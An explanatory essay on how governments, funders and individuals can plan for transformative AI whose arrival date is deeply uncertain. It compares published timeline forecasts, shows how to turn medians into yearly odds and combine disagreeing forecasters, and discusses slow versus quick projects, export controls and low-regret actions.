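# Preparing for transformative technology when its arrival date is unknown

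## Unknown arrival dates and the kinds of preparation

Preparing for transformative technology means deciding how much money, effort and time to spend now on something that could change society within a year, in several decades or not at all. Governments face this decision when they consider hiring inspectors for machines that do not yet exist, companies when they consider replacing software that still works, and individuals when they choose a degree or pay into a pension. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current example. Pandemic influenza and quantum computers that could break today's encryption pose a similar problem, because nobody knows when they might arrive. With the year 2000 computer bug, by contrast, people knew the date but disagreed about how much damage it would do.

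Preparing too early and preparing too late can both do harm. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists what late preparation for AI could bring: dangerous systems in use without safeguards, safety failures in high-stakes settings, and chaotic regulation. The harms of early preparation are harder to see. Money spent on a speculative scenario is not available for a present problem, badly designed rules favour the large firms that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Individuals may also waste years of their lives, as when a student abandons a long training because the profession seems doomed, but the profession survives.

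In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks AI that can take over AI research has a substantial but less than even chance of arriving in 2027. He therefore calls a plan bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case such AI doesn't arrive that year.

### Transformative AI, timelines and deep uncertainty

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of science or by making most workers unemployable. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some later forecasters defined it numerically, for example as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold. Many people instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans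 across most kinds of work, but their definitions differ in ways that matter a lot below.

A timeline is a forecast of when a technology will arrive. It should give probabilities for a range of dates, but in conversation people usually reduce it to one year. The best-known example is the scenario in *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of arrival, were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can easily differ. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and every later year less, 2027 is the most likely year even though the odds against it are four to one.

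Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that when experts continue to disagree, the right response is a broad distribution over dates rather than a "short" or "long" timeline. Ord, who thinks transformative AI is likely about a decade away, also warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual, which the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists as a common error.

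Not knowing a date is often harmless. A life insurer has no idea which of its customers will die this year, but long records of deaths show roughly how many will, and the insurer can set a price. This is risk with known odds. Researchers who study decisions under deep uncertainty use that term for a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things:

1. the right model, meaning how the parts of the system act on one another;
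2. the probabilities to put into the model;
3. the value of the possible outcomes.

AI meets all three conditions. On the model, researchers still dispute whether present methods will reach general intelligence with more computing power and data. On the probabilities, AGI would be a one-time event, so no forecaster has a record of predicting it. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which the experts' dates looked no different from the non-experts'. On values, they point out that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently.

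Deep uncertainty still leaves some usable evidence, however. The same study rates three signals as fairly robust: the growth of computing power, the growth of investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. It rates specific arrival dates as weak signals. The insurer's method fails for AI because it needs one agreed set of odds, and there are several competing sets.

### How far apart the forecasts are

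The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range of forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the group's latest view. The main new evidence came from METR, an independent AI evaluator. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

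The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from that April and May. The institute polls a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in October 2025, but the 2,778 AI researchers it surveyed gave their answers in October 2023, a long time ago in this field.

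| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, in the judgement of most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, even odds by 2050 |
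| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, even odds by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

The institute's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. On that condition, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that AGI arrives this century gives overall odds of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with 20% left for the next century or never. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it puts the even-odds date after 2050. Lifland and colleagues think a comparable or harder milestone may be thirteen months away.

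### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Superhuman AI Researcher is a narrow milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. This could happen inside one laboratory while shops, hospitals and ministries carried on much as before. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters tend to conflate. First, a capability exists, probably within the company that developed it. People then build it into widely used products. Later still, it begins to affect productivity, employment or national security. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

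The delay between the stages can be long. US manufacturing did not see sector-wide productivity gains until two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The delay for AI could be shorter, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and very capable AI might help with its own installation. Mowshowitz lists other events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come well before any visible upheaval.

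But definitions explain much less of the gap between the two medians in the older survey. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do so for every *occupation*. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation of labour also requiring economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues had told respondents in both cases to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what accounts for it. They mention two differences in procedure that might have mattered. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the question about all occupations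 came after several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

They also found that the form of a question alone changes the answer. Respondents from the same profession were asked about high-level machine intelligence in the same month. Some gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of it, and their answers put it 17 years away. Others gave the chance for certain fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Plans based on a single survey median should allow for an error of a decade or more.

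The two forecasts from 2026 are the clearest evidence that forecasters disagree about more than definitions. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute set a lower bar for skill, requiring AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. If definitions explained the gap, the institute's milestone should come first, but its respondents put it decades later. The institute's other conditions add some delay, since the system must be on sale, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and convince most of the panel. The institute also surveyed its respondents in the spring, before METR's report. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

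The remaining dispute is about how AI progress works. People who expect late arrival mostly doubt the step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that outperforms experts at everything, because that step may depend on things like collecting data in fields outside AI. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, the blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026) identifies this as a main point of disagreement and argues that METR's report has no evidence about it, since the report's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. That seems right, so someone could accept every number in the report and still expect a long wait.

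### Why the date may stay unknown until it is close

Sarma and colleagues call waiting for expert consensus "not viable" because the disagreement may last until events settle it. Recent changes in forecasts support their view. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought his median for automating a company's software engineering forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, the group sharply revised its forecast to 2027. Even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's report.

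The group deserves credit for publishing its misses, and other forecasters have missed in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. This is a reason to move the later dates in the table somewhat earlier. It is a weaker reason to trust any particular early date, because accurate forecasts over 18 months are little evidence of how hard the last steps will be. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reached a similar view in its own review, *Shrinking AGI timelines*. It concluded that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable, so they neither establish nor rule out an early arrival.

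### Four kinds of preparation

Since the arrival date is unknown, it helps to sort preparations by how much they depend on it. A household beside a river that may flood illustrates the four kinds.

A **low-regret action** is worth doing, or nearly so, in every plausible scenario, including those in which the technology arrives late or never. For example, a household worried about flooding might clear drains that needed clearing anyway.

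A **hedge** limits the loss in one scenario, and people can make one without assuming that the scenario will happen. For example, a family that thinks a flood is unlikely may still buy flood insurance because the premium is small compared with the price of a ruined house.

**Costly preparation** is spending or sacrifice that helps only in some scenarios and can't be fully recovered in the others. For example, raising the whole ground floor of a house by a metre would save it in a flood, but if no flood came for a century, the owners would have spent a lot of money and gained only a better view.

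An **outright bet on one date** succeeds only if the date is right. The family hears that the flood will come next spring, sells its house at a heavy loss and spends its savings on a year's rent uphill. Their decision looks wise if the flood comes in April, but if it comes five years later, they have neither the house nor the money.

Some policies also bet on a late date, but these bets are easier to miss because they look like carrying on as usual. A government that waits for layoffs before retraining workers assumes that layoffs will build up slowly. Sarma and colleagues say this wait-and-see approach depends on long timelines, just as strict near-term safety requirements depend on short ones. They contrast both with investments that keep their value whenever AI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems.

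The boundaries between these kinds of preparation are not sharp. Building up three months of savings is a low-regret action for almost anyone who can manage it, while building up five years of savings by giving up everything else is costly preparation. Four features of an action determine which kind it is and whether it is worth taking.

Cost is the plainest of them, and it includes time, attention and forgone opportunities as well as money.

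Lead time is the time between starting a preparation and being protected by it. Suppose a government begins a retraining system in December 2026 and needs five years to finish it. Figures from Lifland and colleagues imply a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist by early in the project's second year. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%, so the system would very probably be ready in time. The project's chance of finishing in time can therefore depend heavily on the forecast, although the difference would be smaller if layoffs lagged behind the capability.

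Reversibility is how much a person or organisation can recover of what they put into a preparation if they change their mind. Insurance is easy to reverse because the policy lapses at the end of the year. Raising a building's floor is harder to reverse, as is resigning from a job, since the job has usually gone to someone else.

The last feature is whether the preparation is useful even if nothing happens. Clean drains carry away ordinary rain, and officials who know how to test AI systems already have plenty to test. But the family that rents a home uphill for a year gains nothing from it if there is no flood.

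## Fitting plans to early and late arrival

Anyone planning a retraining system with a five-year lead time most needs a forecast of the chance that the technology will arrive within those five years. Forecasters more often give a median arrival date. To estimate the chance from the median, planners have to assume how the probability is distributed over time.

### Turning a median into yearly odds

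The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that the technology arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If h never changes, the chance of arrival within T years is

1 − e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. The term e^(−hT) is the chance that nothing has happened by year T, and it shrinks by the same fraction every year. At the median it equals one half, so h equals 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the median.

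If the median arrival time is 12 years, h is about 0.058, or a little under 6% a year. The chance of arrival is then 25% within 5 years and 82% within 30. Planners would finish the retraining system too late about one time in four, even though the median arrival time is more than twice their lead time.

This constant-rate curve is useful for rough work, but it is a poor guide to very early or very late arrival. Toby Ord's forecast for transformative AI, published in 2026, also had a median 12 years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within 3 years and a 90% chance within 100. The curve gives a 16% chance within 3 years and reaches 90% after only 40. It gives a 0.3% chance that the wait exceeds a century, compared with Ord's 10%. A planner who cares about the next two years, or about the possibility that nothing happens for generations, should use the forecaster's own figures.

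A constant rate also makes the coming year the most likely one for arrival. That suits an event like a meteorite strike, but a technology that still needs several inventions is unlikely to appear right away, and most published forecasts for AI rise to a peak some years ahead before declining. The formula also leaves out what real forecasters would learn while waiting. Someone with a 12-year median who waits ten years and sees nothing would still have a median of 12 more years.

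### Combining forecasters who disagree

Suppose a public agency trusts two forecasters equally, one with a median of 3 years and the other with a median of 24. The agency should combine the forecasts by averaging their probabilities at each date. If both forecasters use constant hazard rates, then after about 7 years the early forecaster gives an 81% chance that the technology has arrived and the late one gives 19%. The average is 50%, so the combined median is about 7 years, compared with the 13.5 years the agency would get by averaging the two medians.

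The choice of averaging method matters for plans. Averaging the probabilities gives a 41% chance of arrival within five years and a 12% chance of a wait of more than 50 years. A single curve with the averaged median of 13.5 years gives 23% and 8%. The agency that averaged the medians would therefore understate both chances, and would understate the chance of early arrival by nearly half.

A plan made for the midpoint between an early and a late date can fit neither. Suppose one friend says the last train leaves at nine and another says midnight. A traveller who arrives at half past ten will miss the train if the first friend is right, and wait an hour and a half if the second is.

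Statisticians disagree about whether averaging probabilities is the best way to combine forecasts. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting infectious disease, describes two main methods. The linear opinion pool averages the probabilities at each value, and the Vincent average takes the mean of the values at each level of probability. Averaging two medians is the Vincent method applied at the 50% mark. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of over fifty years of research, the Vincent average always gives a narrower forecast, while averaging probabilities generally produces underconfidence. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) also warns that even if each forecaster is well calibrated, so that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time, averaging their probabilities gives a forecast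 that is too wide. But when the individual forecasts are too narrow, the Vincent average can be too narrow as well. The paper recommends testing which method works better for each application.

Nobody can run that test for the arrival of transformative AI, which will happen at most once, so the choice between averaging values and averaging probabilities has to rest on why the forecasters differ. Averaging values makes sense for slightly faulty thermometers in one room, because the true temperature probably lies among the readings. AI forecasters are more like people with rival theories. Some think that automating AI research will lead within months to AI that can do almost everything, while others think the last steps will take decades, and we have no particular reason to expect the truth to fall halfway. Averaging probabilities keeps both theories in the plan. The combined forecast may be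 somewhat too wide, but for a planner that is a smaller error than dropping half the chance of early arrival.

Combining forecasts also makes the hazard rate fall as years pass without arrival, even though each forecaster in the example has a constant rate. The same happens with a box of light bulbs if half are badly made and burn out early. Most of the bulbs still working after a year are good ones, so the failure rate drops although no bulb has improved. Similarly, each year without arrival is evidence against the early forecaster, and the agency should shift its trust towards the late one.

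| Years without arrival | Trust in the early forecaster | Combined hazard rate | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.130 | 7 years |
| 5 | 27% | 0.083 | 14 years |
| 10 | 12% | 0.053 | 20 years |
| 20 | 2% | 0.032 | 23 years |

The table covers only what the agency should conclude from the calendar, and other evidence can easily outweigh that. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates as roughly 2070 in 2018, roughly 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by December 2022. The milestones were not identical, and the group had to infer the first two dates from other statements, but his estimate became about four decades earlier in under five years. Transformative AI did not arrive in any of those years, but the hazard rate can rise during such years if they also bring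 rapid progress.

### Ord's case for a wide forecast

Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to AI policy and careers. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the pace of science and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away.

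Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast must think a rival is very unlikely to have the better judgment, though between equally good forecasters the rival's is better half the time. Second, many of the forecasters give wide ranges themselves, even those known for naming an early year. Ord cites a set of leading estimates, summarised by the research group Epoch AI in 2023, which all put at least 50 years between the date by which the technology has a 10% chance of arriving and the date by which it has a 90% chance.

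His main example is Kokotajlo. In early 2026, as Ord reports it, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks divided up like this by US presidential term:

- 28% during the current term, which ends in January 2029
- 35% during the next term
- 13% during the one after that
- 24% later still

Ord argues that a planner who prepared only for the next term, because arrival was most likely then, would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

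Those figures are now out of date. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, a group that includes Kokotajlo, gave a 35–65% chance that AI of this kind will arrive before 2028. Even the low end of that range is higher than the earlier 28%, which covered a period ending a year later. Ord's advice against planning for one likely date still holds, since at least 35% of the group's probability falls after 2027. But the forecaster he used as his best example of an early and broad forecast now has a considerably narrower one.

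The argument from disagreement also depends on rival forecasters having seen much the same evidence. Ord repeated his 2038 median in a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, adding that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. METR published its report on faster progress at Anthropic four months later. The many forecasts made before that report are a weaker reason to doubt the newer ones than they would be if all the forecasters had read it.

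Ord describes two mistakes that he considers all too common in policy. One is to pick whichever date is convenient, so long as some expert finds it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider that outcome credible. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears up. Ord thinks only knee-jerk responses will be left by then, so a government that waits is in effect choosing its bluntest tools.

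More unusually for someone worried about AI, Ord also defends slow work. He used to think there was no time to write another book. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, finding a publisher, writing, waiting for publication and the year or more it needs to gain influence. But Ord puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within five years at about 1 in 5, which reduces the book's expected value by about 20%, much less than he had assumed. He had similar doubts about *The Precipice*, his earlier book on threats to humanity's survival, but says he now meets people working on those threats who were inspired by it.

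The same reasoning applies to founding a research field, finishing a doctorate or rising through a government department. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance of early arrival.

Ord argues that governments, civil society and academics do too little to hedge against early arrival. He thinks people who already work full time on making AI go well hedge against it heavily and may even be betting on it, though he is unsure of this because it is hard to know everything they are working on. In the July interview he suggested that individuals specialise, some in work for the next year or two and others in work that needs a decade, so that the field as a whole covers the range of possible arrival dates.

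### When a slow project beats a quick one

Ord's argument about the book can be put as a break-even calculation. Suppose a public agency can pay for one of two projects. The quick one is worth 1 whenever the technology arrives. The slow one is worth 3 if arrival takes more than five years and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance of arrival within five years, the slow project has an expected value of 3 × (1 − p), which is higher than the quick project's value only if p is below two thirds.

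More generally, a slow project worth k times as much as the quick one is the better choice if p, its chance of coming too late, is below 1 − 1/k. A project worth twice as much is better as long as that chance is below 50%, and one worth ten times as much as long as it is below 90%. At Ord's 1 in 5, the slow project only has to be worth more than 1.25 times as much. His view that slow work often survives is therefore hard to dispute if one accepts his forecast.

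On Lifland and colleagues' forecasts of November 2026, the agency should choose the quick project. Their range of 35% to 65% runs only to the end of 2027, but it is enough to estimate the probability over five years. At 65%, the first thirteen months alone nearly reach the two-thirds break-even. At 35%, the total would still pass two thirds by the end of 2031 if the hazard rate after 2027 were about 0.17 a year. That rate is modest for forecasters who think AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027.

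Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, supports an even shorter wait. She works at METR but had no part in its report on Anthropic. She concludes from the report that, if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This extrapolation is not a probability estimate. Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should move earlier but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

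An agency that does not know whom to believe can average the probabilities again. If it gives equal weight to the early forecasters, for whom 90% is a plausible five-year figure, and to Ord, at 20%, the combined chance of arrival within five years is 55%. The slow project is then worth 1.35, still slightly more than the quick one, and Ord's book keeps 45% of its value instead of the 80% he had counted on. The quick project becomes the better choice only if the agency gives the early forecasters more than two thirds of the weight.

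So Ord's conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. If we trust the two forecasts equally, a slow project has to be worth about 2.2 times as much as the quick alternative, up from 1.25 times at Ord's own odds. A promising new research field or a treaty might be worth that much, but a project that is only somewhat better for taking longer would not be.

The early forecasts by Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. Mowshowitz points out that joint action by laboratories or governments would push the dates back. If there is a 1 in 4 chance that such action delays arrival beyond five years, the early forecasters' 90% falls to about 68%, almost exactly the break-even point. Someone could therefore accept every technical claim in the November forecasts and still be undecided between the two projects.

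An agency with a larger budget can prepare for both early and late arrival, and it has reason to, because the first team of inspectors does more good than the tenth. In a simple model, every doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same benefit, and work for one scenario is useless in the other. The best split then gives each scenario a share in proportion to its probability multiplied by how useful effort is there. If early arrival has a 40% chance and effort is equally useful in both cases, early arrival should get 40% of the budget. If effort does three times as much good under early arrival, the share rises to two thirds.

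### Reasons to give early arrival extra weight

People in this debate call that multiplier leverage. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, defines it as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be right. Two people with the same forecast may sensibly divide their time differently because they disagree about leverage.

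The usual argument that work has more leverage if AI arrives early is that few people are working on the problem now. If AI becomes transformative in 2027, those people will make up most of the effort, whereas by 2045 governments and large charities will have had years to join in, and one more person will matter less. Early arrival also leaves little time to notice and correct mistakes, so work that prevents them is worth more. Taylor and MacAskill accept that the risk of AI taking control from humans is probably higher if AI arrives early, partly because capabilities would rise faster once AI had automated AI research. Efforts to restrain a powerful system with weaker, trusted ones would have less time to keep up.

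Preparations are also easier to target if the technology arrives soon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that in that case people can already make a good guess at which companies will build it, what methods they will use and which politicians will be in office. All of these are harder to predict for 2040.

The newsletter Multiplier has a worked example of how much leverage can matter. A student is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the student 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would be exactly equal, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effect equals seven years of ordinary work.

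The essay then replaces that single date with a range of dates, using Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will happen: 15% of their importance falls before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% later. The student who skips the degree is at work for the 60 points of importance up to 2036. The student who takes it misses the first 15 but gets 1.4 times the remaining 45, which makes 63, so the degree wins. Finally, the essay accounts for leverage by counting work before 2029 three times and work after 2036 at one third. With the weights scaled back to 100, skipping the degree wins by about 87 to 60.

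The essay's author admits that the factor of three may be totally wrong, since it comes from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. The exact figure hardly matters for this student, though, because the original choice was so close. With Greenblatt's estimates, any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 makes the degree the worse option. If the degree tripled the student's effectiveness, it would easily be worth doing even with a multiplier of three.

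### Reasons to give late arrival extra weight

The case for planning for late arrival rests mainly on what people can build up in the meantime. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord expected the effort to reduce them to last for decades, and he identified one reason to leave work until later and several to do it sooner.

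The reason to leave specific research until later is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. A researcher who spends a decade on one way of making AI safe may find that the danger lay in another part of the field, or that ordinary AI companies would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

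Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Changing direction early helps because a movement heading the wrong way wastes more effort the longer it continues. Early education gives a person more years to use the skill. Growth can matter most. Ord suggested that an hour spent persuading others to join a cause could produce a hundred hours of work later, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. He thought it plausible that early work of this sort could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later.

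Some research also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that it has to go through stages that extra staff can't speed up, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least certain about this point. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

In 2014, Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on strategy, training and growth, and leaving more of the direct research for later. He made exceptions for early research that helps people choose a direction or gives the subject academic respectability. A survey of 174 experts at the time gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, though leading researchers put the date at 2050. Ord's current median of 2038 is close to those figures, but the decade he had in mind has passed. By the essay's reasoning, the balance should have moved some way towards direct work even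 for someone whose expected date has barely changed, and most of the way for anyone who accepts the November 2026 forecasts.

Growth remains a strong argument for people who expect a long wait. The Forethought note reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money for this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, its resources would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Taylor and MacAskill add that a later date allows time for better strategic ideas, and that a slower transition might let people hire large numbers of AI workers under human control. They also list risks, including that the movement could fizzle out or the field could become so crowded that new money achieves less.

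Taylor and MacAskill also argue that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the world is likely to go well afterwards. They compare scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated around 2027, 2035 and 2045, and both estimate that the future would on average be best in the 2035 scenario. For 2027 they worry more about a small group seizing power during a sudden change, and for 2045 about the greater influence of authoritarian governments. Taylor's figures make the 2035 future 29% more valuable than the 2027 one, and MacAskill's make it 54% more valuable. On these estimates, someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

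These percentages are fragile. Taylor rates the overall value of the 2027 future at 0.21 and MacAskill at 0.044, nearly a fivefold difference, and they describe some of their inputs as "illegible guesses". They say the 2027 future could have come out on top if they had made the estimates on another day. Their advice on which dates different groups should plan for is still useful. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should lean towards early arrival, because skilled people, unlike money, would be in short supply. Funders should lean towards the mid-2030s, since it takes years to build organisations that can spend large sums well. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively suggest even later dates for people trying to improve the long-run future in other ways, such as by preventing coups.

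### Policies that backfire if arrival is late

A slow project that comes too late is wasted, but some quick policies help if the technology arrives early and do harm if it doesn't. Ord's example is the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in 2022. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, the restrictions may hold back a rival at the decisive moment. If it arrives in 2035, China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and could be ahead. Ord says the White House considered this possibility when it drafted the rules but was concentrating on shorter timelines.

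The Brookings commentary *If superintelligence isn’t imminent...* (2026) argues that the case for the chip restrictions depends on when superintelligence arrives. A blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were a few years away and needed chips that only the United States could supply. Otherwise it shuts American firms out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and lets Chinese chips take their place. The article reports that Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman recommend the opposite. They want controls as tight as officials can enforce because they think a lead in superintelligence would be hard for others to copy quickly.

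The article favored looser controls because, in February 2026, its author thought AI progress had stalled. Todd's scoring of forecasts in October and METR's report in November have since undermined that premise. The article's conditional argument is still sound, but it now supports tight controls more than it did when Brookings published it.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, denies that the controls backfire and calls it a myth that they only encourage China to develop its own semiconductor industry (FDD 2025). China's government has been funding domestic chips since 2014, eight years before the restrictions, and FDD argues that well-chosen controls raise China's costs and delay its progress. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but a weaker one to Ord's worry that they strengthened it, because spending since 2014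 doesn't show how much harder Chinese firms have tried since 2022. Ord doesn't estimate that either, and says only that the controls "may well" have backfired by 2035.

The essay *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argues that if AI arrives soon, it is too late to build up chip production, and that if AI arrives late, the advantage will go to whoever benefits most from using it. After readers objected, the author conceded that export controls probably would matter. A ban on sales can take effect almost at once, while a new factory takes years to build, so only the ban would help much if AI arrives soon.

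Such a policy is worth adopting if the chance of early arrival (within five years) multiplied by the gain is greater than the chance of late arrival multiplied by the loss. If the chance of early arrival is 25%, which goes with a 12-year median, the gain from controls under early arrival would have to be at least three times the loss under late arrival. If it is 55%, the figure from averaging Ord with the early forecasters, controls would be worth adopting even if the gain were slightly smaller than the loss. Officials could repeal the controls later, but repeal would not close the factories that China had built in the meantime.

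People who warn about AI face a similar risk with their credibility. Ord expects some of the public to dismiss them if 2027 passes without incident, because many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction. He also told Wiblin that he worries about companies giving up their principles to please whoever is in government, and about safety advocates doing the same to please whichever company is ahead. The people they are trying to please may well be the ones who matter if transformative AI is two years away, but if it is ten years away, different people may be in charge, and the advocates will have given up their principles for influence they can no longer use.

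## Finding actions that pay off in every scenario

A low-regret action is worth taking whenever the technology arrives, so people who disagree completely about timelines can still agree to take it, and can start before anyone settles the argument. The case for chip controls or loud public warnings depends on a forecast, because both can backfire if the technology arrives later than their supporters expected. It is hard to tell which actions are low-regret, because people promoting a project tend to say that it is.

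### A test for low-regret actions

The following test needs no probabilities:

1. List the plausible scenarios. For transformative AI there are at least four: early arrival, late arrival, no arrival, and arrival in an unexpected form. For example, governments might prepare for mass unemployment and then face a wave of cyberattacks.
2. Estimate the action's net benefit in each scenario, meaning its benefits minus its costs.
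3. Ask what else the money or time would have bought.

An action passes if it comes out ahead, or only slightly behind, in every scenario, and if no other use of the money is clearly better.

Suppose a public agency is considering two projects. One is a small team that can test AI systems, at a cost of £4 million over ten years. The other is a standby system for paying an income to everyone who loses a job to AI, at a cost of £40 million. The agency's officials estimate these net benefits, in millions of pounds:

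| Scenario | Testing team | Standby payments system |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | +8 | +60 |
| Late arrival | +6 | −20 |
| No arrival | +1 | −38 |
| Unexpected form | +3 | −35 |

The testing team is worth its cost in every row. The agency already buys AI software, so even if AI never advances beyond its present level, the team can keep the agency from paying for products that don't work. The payments system does far more good if AI arrives early, but by a late arrival its software would be obsolete, and in the other two scenarios hardly anyone would claim. It therefore isn't worth its cost in every scenario. It might still be worth building, but the agency can't know that without estimating how likely early arrival is.

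The third step can change the result. If spending the £4 million on fraud investigators would bring a net benefit of £2 million in any scenario, the testing team does better in three scenarios and £1 million worse if AI never arrives. That loss is small, so the team still counts as a low-regret action. But if the investigators would bring a net benefit of £7 million, the team is the better choice only under early arrival, so it is no longer low-regret.

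### Where the term comes from

The term "no regrets" comes from climate policy. In the early 1990s, when many governments still doubted that global warming justified much spending, supporters of insulation and efficient engines argued that these would pay for themselves in lower fuel bills even if the doubters were right. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, used the term in its 1995 assessment for measures whose benefits besides limiting climate change at least cover their cost.

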